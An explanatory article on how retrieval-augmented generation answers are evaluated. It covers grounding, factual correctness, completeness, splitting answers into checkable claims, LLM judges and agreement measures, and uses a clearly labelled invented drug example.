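# Judging AI answers against retrieved evidence: grounding, correctness, completeness and uncertainty

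## The question, the evidence and the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text. A RAG system first fetches passages relevant to the question from a collection of documents. The model then writes the answer from them, usually with citations. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) calls RAG a default way to build search assistants and customer-support bots, and lists finance, healthcare and law among the fields that use it. Retrieval can provide information missing from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which isn't updated after training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of such missing information.

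An answer written from retrieved passages can still be bad in several largely unrelated ways. The passages may be out of date. The model may add something that none of them contains, report an uncertain finding as settled, or answer half the question very well and leave the rest unanswered. A single quality score doesn't show which of these happened, so evaluators judge answers on several separate criteria.

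### How the system produces an answer

The work starts before anyone asks a question. The system cuts its documents into chunks and builds an index of them. In the design now most common, an encoder turns every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns that into a vector too, and compares it with each chunk by cosine similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

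sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

where q is the vector of the question and e that of the chunk. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the chunks with the highest values, often a few dozen or fewer.

BM25, an older keyword method that matches exact terms, is still often the safer choice for proper names and identifiers, but it misses passages that make the same point in other words. Tang and colleagues therefore describe running both kinds of search and merging the two rankings as a robust default. Another model may then reorder the candidates, and the system pastes the best ones into the prompt with the question.

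*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical prompt, in which each passage has a number and a note of its source and page. The instructions are to answer only from the passages, to say so if they do not contain enough information, and to cite them by number. Nothing in the system enforces these instructions. The model can still write a sentence from its parametric knowledge and put a passage number after it.

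In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The retrieved evidence is then everything those searches delivered to the model, and anyone judging the answer later needs a record of it.

### What an evaluator has in hand

An evaluator may have the question, the retrieved passages, the answer with its citations and sometimes a reference answer, prepared in advance and treated as correct for scoring.

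In the 2025 RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public test series run by the US standards institute NIST, for example, participants received 105 questions, each a few sentences long. Their systems had to answer each question in at most 400 words and link each sentence of the answer to passages from a fixed collection (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). In one of the tasks, the organisers also supplied the ranked passages, so that differences between answers came from the writing and not from the search.

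An evaluator can conclude less when some of this material is missing. Tang and colleagues point out that an evaluator with only a reference answer can judge whether a system's answer is right, but cannot tell whether the system failed to find the decisive passage or found it and ignored it. With the passages, an evaluator can also check whether they support the answer, though a well-supported answer will still be wrong if the passages are wrong. Reference answers also cost money to write and do not transfer well between subject areas, which is part of why Murugaraj and colleagues built an evaluation toolkit that does not need them.

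A model can also give a correct answer either because it used the passages or because it already knew the answer. Before crediting the retrieval, Tang and colleagues want evidence that the model could not have answered correctly without the passages and that the passages changed its answer. The four items above cannot provide this evidence, so the system has to be run again with passages removed or altered.

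### Five criteria

The unit for most of the checking is the claim, one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. The criteria are these:

- Grounding: a claim is grounded if the retrieved evidence supports it, whether or not it is true.
- Factual correctness: a claim is factually correct if it is true in the world, whether or not the retrieved evidence supports it.
- Completeness: an answer is complete if it contains every vital nugget, a nugget being a fact that a good answer may contain and a vital one a fact that it must.
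- Unsupported claims: an answer is free of these if it makes no claim that the retrieved evidence contradicts or does not address.
- Strength of wording: an answer passes if it sounds as sure as the evidence allows and no surer, so that it does not put "causes" where the source reports an association.

The same check measures grounding and identifies unsupported claims. Grounding is the share of claims that pass, and the check also lists the claims that fail and how they fail. Citation support is narrower than grounding because it concerns only the passage that the answer cites for a sentence. That passage may not support the sentence even when another retrieved passage does.

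### Words with several meanings

The literature has other names for most of these ideas, and their meanings overlap confusingly. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of these, 75% aimed to "cite", 62% to "attribute" and 13% to "quote", though the reviewers regard the work as similar. Together, the papers used 300 different metrics.

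"Hallucination" has changed meaning the most. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first meant output with no basis in the model's input, then broadened to include output that is factually wrong in general. "Faithfulness" usually means consistency with a source or with the question, but *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) also records a use in which a text is faithful if it accurately represents the model's internal reasoning.

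Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) carefully define "attribution" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately make no judgement about whether s is true, which "factuality" usually requires. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, draws a similar distinction by checking claims against the retrieved passages for faithfulness and against a wider knowledge base for factuality.

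Even so, researchers use these labels inconsistently. That study bases its factuality check partly on FActScore, a metric that splits a text into small facts and verifies each. Schreieder and colleagues list the same metric under attribution, which they define as excluding factual correctness. Their "correctness" category also covers summaries that omit key content.

"Completeness" also has more than one meaning. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) it means that the output includes all critical information from the input, so an answer could meet that standard while missing everything the search failed to find. Murugaraj and colleagues instead measure it against the different parts of the question. Readers who see a faithfulness score of 0.9 or a completeness score of 0.8 therefore have to check what was compared with what.

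From here on, an answer is "grounded" if the retrieved evidence supports it and "factually correct" if it is true of the world. "Faithfulness" appears only in "citation faithfulness", which means that the model used the cited passage to produce the sentence rather than attaching it afterwards. The other terms appear only where a source uses them.

### LLM judges and two measures of agreement

People can apply all of these criteria by reading, but reading is slow, so much of what researchers know about RAG answers comes from LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to grade another model's answer. The judge receives a description of the criterion and some of the evaluator's material, and returns a label or a score. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), for instance, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns 1 if the two answers are consistent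 in meaning and 0 otherwise. At TREC, the judge for citation support received an answer sentence and its cited passage, and chose between full, partial and no support.

Judges make mistakes, so researchers compare their labels with those of people. Raw agreement flatters a judge, since two graders who labelled at random would also coincide some of the time, and very often if one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

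κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the confusion of terms. It used 900 answers that three small models had given to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator marked each answer as hallucinated or not based on factual correctness, and seven LLM judges then graded the same answers. The experiment involved no retrieval, only a short reference answer for each question. One version of the judges' instructions counted anything the reference did not support as hallucinated, while another counted only contradictions and false specific claims.

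The annotator flagged 153 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, one of the models. With the first instructions, the judge GPT-5.4 flagged 297, including all 153 of the annotator's and 144 others. The two agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. Chance alone would give 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01, or about 51%, so kappa was only 0.02. With the second instructions, agreement on the same answers rose to 81% and kappa to 0.62.

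Across the answers of all three models, GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.02–0.31 under the first set of instructions to 0.62–0.78 under the second. Two human annotators who independently labelled a subset reached 0.81. In a control experiment with the smaller judge GPT-5-mini, adding structure to the prompt without changing the criterion made no detectable difference, which suggests that the change of criterion caused the improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 0.69 and 0.76 under both sets of instructions, perhaps because it read the first set more loosely. Most of GPT-5.4's apparent unreliability arose because the first instructions told it to look for support, while the annotator had judged truth.

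Kendall's tau compares rankings. Often a developer does not need a system's exact score, only to know whether it beats another system. Tau goes through every pair of systems and counts the pair as concordant if both graders put the two in the same order, and as discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Where there are no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The TREC results reported by Upadhyay and colleagues supply a small example. The table gives the average share of vital nuggets that the answers of four systems fully contained, first as human assessors judged it and then as an LLM judge did, with the same nuggets.

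| System | Human assessors | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Only the top two systems change places, so five of the six pairs are concordant and τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The LLM judge also scored all four systems 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the assessors did, which τ doesn't measure. A judge with a high τ may therefore rank systems well but still score them inaccurately.

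### An invented example: drug Z

The following case, including drug Z, the studies, the leaflet and the numbers, is invented so that every criterion applies to it.

A user asks a RAG system whether drug Z prevents strokes in older adults and what the highest daily dose is. The system retrieves three passages.

- P1 describes a 2019 observational study of 4,200 people over 65, in which the researchers recorded who took the drug but did not decide it. Users had about 20% fewer strokes. The study could not show that the drug was the cause.
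- P2 describes a 2023 randomised trial of 900 people over 65, in which chance decided who got the drug. It found no significant difference in strokes.
- P3 is a leaflet from 2020. It gives a limit of 100 mg a day and directs patients to take the drug with food.

The model writes an answer of four sentences, with its citations in brackets:

- (a) Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults [P1].
- (b) The highest daily dose is 100 mg [P3].
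- (c) It is taken with food [P1].
- (d) It was approved in 2011 [no citation].

An evaluator who looked beyond the passages would find that larger trials of drug Z showed no protective effect against stroke, and that the regulator cut the maximum dose to 75 mg a day in 2024. The evaluator would also confirm that the drug was approved in 2011 and that patients should take it with food.

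## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The drug Z answer has four sentences, and the passages bear on each differently. An evaluator who gives the whole answer one verdict has to be either too strict or too lenient. Rashkin and colleagues take the strict approach. Their annotators fail an output if any part of it lacks support, so an answer with one unsupported part gets the same verdict as one with no support at all. A lenient evaluator might pass the whole drug Z answer, including the sentence about strokes, because most of it looks fine.

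*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) gives two generated biographies as an example. A trusted source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other, but a rule that requires every fact to be supported scores both at zero. Judging each sentence separately helps only partly, because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. In the biographies ChatGPT wrote for the study, 40% of sentences did, and the average sentence contained 4.4 facts.

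Many evaluators of RAG systems therefore count claims. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested systems on questions about Canadian case law and found that the retrieved documents failed to support 8–29% of the claims in the answers. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Irany and Akwafuo, 2026) reports a pilot with five documents and 25 questions, in which an LLM judge passed all 200 claims extracted from the answers. These percentages depend on how the evaluator splits answers into claims, which can be done in many ways.

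### From FActScore to Claimify

FActScore set the pattern in 2023. A language model broke each sentence of a biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and people corrected the result. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ s(a), summed over every fact a in A_y

where A_y is the list of facts in the answer, and s(a) is 1 if the trusted source supports fact a and 0 if it does not. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source. With the retrieved evidence in its place, the formula gives the share of grounded claims.

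Biographies suit this method because they consist mostly of plain facts. Other answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, and FActScore extracts those too. It also leaves pronouns unchanged, so one of its facts reads "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying the person. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addresses both problems. It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. It processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can replace "his" with a name. It extracted 2.3 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from short stories. Three raters compared its lists of claims with those of SAFE, a descendant of FActScore, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

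Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, turned the work into separate steps. In their method, Claimify, ordinary software does the first step and a language model the others:

1. Split the answer into sentences, and keep the question and some neighbouring sentences with each as context.
2. Select what is checkable. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the stars and stripes should stay and "iconic" should go.
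3. Resolve ambiguity, if the question and the context allow it.
4. Break the sentence into claims, adding in square brackets any context that the sentence only implied.

In its third step, which is unusual, Claimify drops a whole sentence, including any clear parts, if the context doesn't resolve an ambiguity in it. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. Dropping such sentences avoids guesswork, but it also leaves a vague answer with fewer claims that can fail. An evaluator who uses Claimify should report how many sentences it dropped.

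Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extractors on answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches. Claimify captured 88% of the verifiable pieces of information and VeriScore 56%. DnD captured 92%, but it also extracted about 80% of the unverifiable pieces. If an extractor misses a claim, that claim can't count against the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the test and Claimify, which performed best overall. GPT-4o did the grading, though the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels when they checked 80 sentences by hand.

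### Restoring the context

Rashkin and colleagues explain clearly what a restored claim should be. In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence on its own. The full statement it makes in context, which linguists call its explicature, is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

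Let x be a sentence said at time t, and let its context c be t together with the preceding sentences. An explicature of x is a sentence that is true under the same conditions as x in c, and that a reader can understand knowing only t. Replacing a pronoun with a name isn't always enough, since "George Harrison was 25 years old" still doesn't tell the reader when. The fragment "25 years old", given as a reply, would have the same explicature as the full sentence. The reply "the band was The Beatles" has none, because nothing in the conversation tells the reader which band is meant. Rashkin and colleagues count such replies separately as uninterpretable. They also hide the source until the annotator has decided whether the reply is interpretable, since a reader who can see the source tends to fill in the gaps from it.

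In the drug Z answer, "It is taken with food" becomes "Drug Z is taken with food", and "The highest daily dose is 100 mg" becomes "The highest daily dose of drug Z is 100 mg". The second sentence also depends on t, because its present tense refers to the limit on the day the user asks. If the extractor looked at the leaflet and wrote "The highest daily dose of drug Z was 100 mg in 2020", it would turn an outdated statement into a true one, and the evaluator would never see the error. To prevent such corrections, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts the extractor to copy each claim as it stands, even if it looks wrong or contradictory. The added context should come from the question and the answer, not from the passages or the extractor's own knowledge.

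An extracted claim can look complete but lack context that affects its verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. If an extractor produces "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker could find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and mark the claim false. To test for this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and compare the results. With Google as the search engine, about a fifth of the claims from every extractor failed, because either the verdict changed or the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one. Claimify did slightly better than the others, with 80.6% of its claims passing against about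 78%.

Simpler faults are rarer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misreported the original answer and 13 that couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. Programs can catch some of these faults. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a checker that detects the missing name in the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" and restores "Albert Einstein".

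### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims most often loses a qualifier. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". RefChecker, an older method, splits this sentence into subject-relation-object triples, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the year or the exclusion. A checker using a source that includes the overseas departments would reject that claim, although the original sentence was correct.

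Keeping everything in one claim means that a single wrong detail fails the whole claim. TriQua separates the core statement from its qualifiers, checks them together, and scores them separately. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would get two thirds of the credit. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. That is a small gain, but the method also shows which detail failed.

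An extracted claim can lose the context that shows who a name refers to. From "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", an extractor might keep only "Miller has been described as an architect". Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a checker that marks this claim "supported" because of a page about a different man, John Miller, who designs buildings.

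Links between statements are the most easily lost when an answer is split. For example, splitting "The patient is tired because her iron is low" at "because" yields two claims that may both be true even if something else is causing the tiredness, so checking them would miss the error. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in medical answers in *MedSNIP*, and note that "and" can matter in the same way, since a diagnosis may rest on several findings together when none would be enough alone. In a historical example from Song and colleagues, the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct loses its point if it is split at all.

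Finally, splitting can produce claims that aren't worth checking. Song and colleagues found "3.2 is a number" among SAFE's claims. They also found a sentence split into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best, and it is one of the best in the world. If the praise were wrong, the split version would still score two out of four, while the whole sentence would score zero.

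Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could be divided until it yields "California exists". Current instructions therefore differ on how far to split. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) specifies facts that are "granular but not oversegmented", and keeps a list about one subject together. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, would instead split "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" into four claims. Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two of the four claims are true and the sentence would score 50%, whereas it would score zero as a single claim.

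### How much the splitter changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect using biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. They computed FActScore with several splitters, keeping the biographies, the checking model and the source the same. Most of the splitters were language model prompts that differed mainly in their worked examples. One used PredPatt, a program that splits sentences by their grammar, and then had a language model tidy the pieces.

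| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | Score of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
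| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

The share of supported claims in GPT-4's biographies ranges from 36% to 56%, depending on the splitter. Most of that gap comes from PredPatt, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without PredPatt, the average score varies by about two points and GPT-4's score by five. The ranking of the models is also fairly stable. GPT-4 comes first with every prompt-based splitter, but falls behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B with PredPatt. Producing more claims does not reliably raise the score, since the splitters with the most and the fewest claims have the same average.

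The splitter introduced some of the errors that the original scores counted against the model that wrote the biography. When Wanner and colleagues removed every claim that did not follow from the sentence it came from, the average scores rose by between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The filter takes little work, and anyone comparing two RAG systems should apply it and use the same splitter for both. A difference of three or four points between scores from different splitters could easily come from the splitting.

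### Sentences or claims

Judging an answer claim by claim costs more than judging it sentence by sentence. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 7.9 sentences but 34.7 facts, and human annotation cost about $4 per biography. However, a single claim is simpler to judge. A half-right sentence needs a label such as "partial support", which Min and colleagues consider subjective and likely to divide annotators. Their annotators labelled single facts and agreed on 88–96% of them. Song and colleagues had three people check 50 claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82%, with a kappa of 0.73. Neither study also had people judge the same text by sentence, so the figures show that judging claims is workable, but not that it produces more agreement.

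Splitting a short statement into smaller claims can make the verdict less accurate. Liu and colleagues compared methods on ClearFacts, a collection of short but difficult claims that come with their evidence. They used F1, which combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives found. A large Qwen model scored 86.2% when it judged each claim whole, 85.9% when TriQua split the claims first, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. With a smaller model, judging claims whole led by at least four points. TriQua fell behind mainly by rejecting claims that the evidence supported, because one wrongly rejected piece is enough to fail a whole claim. A RAG evaluator also often has a short sentence to judge and the passages already retrieved.

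Iqbal and colleagues tried a unit between the two, the "snippet", which keeps a conclusion with its reasons or a cause with its effect. They started with 276 medical answers that physicians had already checked as 5,755 atomic claims, and grouped the claims by hand into 2,524 snippets. Language models then judged the units from their own knowledge, without retrieved evidence. GPT-5.4's F1 at finding false statements rose from 0.32 with atomic claims to 0.43 with snippets. In a separate breakdown by type, F1 on chains of causes and conditions rose from 0.30 to 0.39. Snippets are also worded more clearly, but rewording the atomic claims without grouping them produced only about a quarter of the gain on causal chains. However, the scores for atomic claims and snippets cover different items. One false clause can make a whole snippet false, and if false units are more common among snippets, that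 alone would raise F1.

The benefit also depends on the judge and on whether people or a model do the grouping. When GPT-5.4 did it, with atomic claims as an intermediate step, four of the six judges did worse than they had with atomic claims. With GPT-5.4 as the splitter, the whole grouping process cost 19% more than checking atomic claims, but with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B it cost 34% less.

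These results favour splitting a sentence only where its parts could pass or fail a check independently. "Drug Z was approved in 2011 and is taken with food" should become two claims, but a sentence whose point is the connection between its parts should stay whole.

### Splitting sentence (a)

Splitting even a short sentence like "Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults" can drop its causal claim. An extractor designed to produce the smallest facts might return "Some older adults take drug Z" and "Older adults who took drug Z had fewer strokes". The observational study, P1, reports both, but the split leaves out "prevents", the only part that P1 could not show. Adding a third claim, "Drug Z is the reason they had fewer strokes", restores the causal link.

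In the table, a claim is grounded if at least one passage supports it. Sentences (b), (c) and (d) each contain one claim. The leaflet supports the claims in (b) and (c), but no passage mentions the approval in (d).

| Treatment of sentence (a) | Grounded claims in (a) | Grounded claims in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left whole | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Split, with the causal link lost | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
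| Split, with the link as a third claim | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The answer is the same in every row. In the last row, the evaluator can detect the error, but the error counts for less because two easy claims that the user never asked about are counted too.

Wanner and colleagues' filter would not catch the second row, because both claims more or less follow from the original sentence. The loss shows up only when checking whether the claims together support the original sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes recombining the claims and having a model estimate the probability that they do. Older adults who took the drug had fewer strokes, but it doesn't follow that the drug prevented any, so a good model should give this split a low probability.

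## Grounding and unsupported claims

Once the answer is split into claims, the evaluator has to decide whether the retrieved passages support each one. This is easy when, for example, the leaflet on drug Z and the answer both give a limit of 100 mg a day. But some claims depend on a sum, on general knowledge or on two passages read together, and careful readers will disagree about those unless they share a definition of support.

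### The "According to" test

The definition used here is the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues, where s is the claim and P is a set of passages that can support it jointly. A claim passes if the sentence "According to P, s" would convince a generic hearer, meaning an ordinary speaker of the language who has no private information about the speaker. The evaluator chooses how confident this hearer must be. Whether a passage supports a claim can also depend on when the claim is made. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of death as 29 November 2001 supports the claim "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2021, but not in 2010.

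Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators a simpler version, in which they put "according to the news article" in front of the output and asked whether the result was accurate. The annotators could not assume anything beyond the text. An output failed if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail.

Five annotators judged each item, and pairs of them agreed 88–92% of the time, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement among any number of raters, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Two of the researchers also annotated 100 items and discussed them until they agreed. The annotators agreed less with these expert labels than with one another, with an alpha of 0.54 for conversational answers and 0.61 for news summaries. Most disagreements came from vague sources or outputs, where the researchers tended to be stricter.

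A reply can pass even if the model didn't use the passage. When one small model in the study didn't see the passages, 25% of its interpretable replies still passed, compared with 88% when it did. A text can also fail without being bad. Summaries that journalists wrote for their own articles passed only 54% of the time, while the output of a program that copied sentences from the articles passed 99% of the time.

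The test is close to textual entailment, an older idea in language research. A premise entails a hypothesis if someone who accepts the premise should conclude that the hypothesis is true. Most automatic checkers rely on entailment, which usually gives the same result as the test. But any passage entails "100 is less than 200", while nobody would affirm "According to the leaflet, 100 is less than 200". A checker that compares single sentences can also pass a sentence that the model copied without the caveat that followed it. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators would fail that sentence for missing context.

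### Supported, contradicted or not addressed

There are three possible outcomes:

- Supported: a reader who trusts the passages should accept the claim.
- Contradicted: a reader who trusts the passages should reject it.
- Not addressed: the passages leave the claim open, because they are about something else or because they stop short of it.

Passages that contain only part of the evidence for a claim are easy to mistake for support. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses the label "insufficient" for passages that mention the right people but not the relation between them, or that supply only one of two necessary facts. A search engine will rank such passages highly because they are on the right topic.

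Contradicted claims and unaddressed ones are both unsupported, but they suggest different faults. If the retrieved passages contradict a claim, the system had the relevant information and misreported it. If they don't address the claim, the search may have missed something, or the model may have drawn the claim from what it learned in training, in which case it could well be true.

### Arithmetic and background knowledge

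Rashkin and colleagues invented a hard case. The evidence gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of "The Fellowship of the Ring", 179 for "The Two Towers" and 201 for "The Return of the King". The claim is that the full "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, because the evidence specifies the edition only for the first film.

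The researchers list this as a difficult example and don't settle it. It seems reasonable to accept the arithmetic, which adds no information, and to examine the assumptions more closely. Most hearers would probably accept those too, since an edition named once in a list presumably applies to the whole list. An evaluator who wants near-certainty could reject them, because the films also exist in longer versions.

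Names cause the same problem in real data. In one conversation from the study, the system replied that John Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756. The passage names both Abigail Smith Adams and John Adams in picture captions, but reports only that "adams" began reading law that year. The annotators accepted the reply, while the two researchers did not. Readers who already know that John Adams was a lawyer are likely to miss that the passage doesn't identify which Adams it means.

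Deciding how much common knowledge a claim may rely on is harder. If a passage says that a trial took place in Lyon and the answer says it took place in France, few people would object. If the answer adds that Lyon lies on the Rhône, that may be just as well known, but it is a separate fact that the passage does not contain. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that a reader needs to understand the passage and count any further fact as unsupported. People will still apply this rule differently, so the instructions to annotators or judges should include a few examples.

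### Support from several passages

Two passages can together support a claim that neither supports alone. For example, if one names a film's director and the other gives that person's birthplace, the two support a claim about where the film's director was born.

Software often scores each passage against the claim separately and then combines the scores, and Qiu and colleagues explain why this fails. Taking the highest score accepts a claim when one passage looks supportive but another fact the claim needs is missing. Taking the average hides a decisive passage among irrelevant ones. If one passage has a 0.95 probability of contradicting the claim and four others have a probability of 0.02 each, the average is only about 0.21.

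They tested this on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require more than one fact. They left the evidence complete in some examples, and in others they removed a necessary fact, substituted passages that were irrelevant or merely on the same topic, or changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes.

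Averaging the passage scores reached 0.65. SURE-RAG reached 0.91 by giving a small classifier several figures, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and the disagreement among passages. A model trained to read the question, the answer and all the passages together reached 0.89, so SURE-RAG's method is not essential. GPT-4o, which also read everything together but was not trained on these examples, reached 0.73.

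The order reversed on HaluBench, a separate hallucination benchmark, where GPT-4o's F1 at finding unsafe answers was 0.74 and SURE-RAG's was 0.33. Training SURE-RAG on artificial gaps in the evidence evidently did little to prepare it for HaluBench. Artificial tests can also contain unintended clues to the right answer. In an earlier attempt with scientific claims, a classifier that used only text length outscored the method being tested by about a fifth.

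### Passages that disagree about a claim

The three outcomes describe a single passage well, but a set of passages can both support and contradict the same claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) takes an example from VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases and another 40,627. A checker that looks only for support would find the first figure and pass the claim.

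Their method returns two sets of passages for each claim, one supporting and one contradicting. It builds the supporting set as follows:

1. A scorer, here a small entailment model, estimates the probability p⁺ that a passage supports the claim. The mismatch between them is A⁺ = 1 − p⁺.
2. The researchers take n claims whose supporting passages people have already marked. For each claim they note the smallest mismatch among those passages.
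3. They sort the n values in ascending order and take the value at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold τ. Here α is the risk of a miss that they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new claim, the set contains every retrieved passage whose mismatch is at most τ.

For example, with 99 marked claims and α = 0.10, k is 90. If the 90th value is 0.35, the set includes every passage with a support probability of at least 0.65. Repeating the same steps with contradiction probabilities gives the other set.

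The supporting set then contains at least one truly supporting passage with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that such a passage was retrieved and that the new claim is exchangeable with the marked ones (roughly, that it comes from the same pool). The probability that both sets contain a right passage is at least 1 − 2α. In a test with α = 0.05 on 1,196 claims that had evidence on both sides, both sets contained a right passage for 92.1% of the claims, compared with the guaranteed 90%. When Jenkins and Cardei moved to FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, coverage fell short of its target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

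The guarantee covers the passages shown to a reviewer, not the verdict on the claim. When both sets contain passages, the verdict follows the set with the highest-scoring passage, so its accuracy depends on the scorer. VitaminC could barely test the verdicts because 803 of the 804 claims with a single right verdict were supported, and a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 99.9%.

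A claim ordinarily counts as grounded if one passage, or several together, support it, even if another passage contradicts it. The "According to" test allows this because P can be just the passages that agree. Qiu and colleagues are stricter and treat an unresolved conflict as insufficient evidence. Under either rule, the evaluator should record the contradicting passage because a user would want to know about it.

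### Sentences that need no support

Some sentences make no claim about the world. Rashkin and colleagues leave out questions such as "Have you heard that album?", though they suggest that evaluators might check what a question presupposes. Greetings and offers of further help also need no evidence.

Advice needs a source if it makes a factual claim, as in "Doctors advise against raising the dose". An instruction such as "Ask your doctor before you raise the dose" makes no such claim. A statement about the evidence itself, such as "None of the passages gives a dose for children", also needs checking, and the evaluator has to read all the passages to confirm it.

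The most disputed exemption is the one for well-known facts. If evaluators skip these facts, the score depends on what each evaluator considers well known. It is cleaner to count them as unsupported and mark them separately as harmless.

### From single claims to the whole answer

An evaluator can score an answer by the share of its claims judged grounded, by the number judged unsupported, or as pass or fail, where an answer passes only if no claim is judged unsupported. These scores can give very different impressions of the same system.

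If 100 answers make ten claims each and the passages support 950 of the 1,000 claims, then 95% of the claims are grounded and the average answer has half an unsupported claim. The number of answers that pass depends on how the 50 unsupported claims are distributed among the answers.

| Where the 50 unsupported claims are | Share of claims grounded | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same five answers | 95% | 95% |
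| Scattered at random | 95% | about 60% |
| One each in 50 answers | 95% | 50% |

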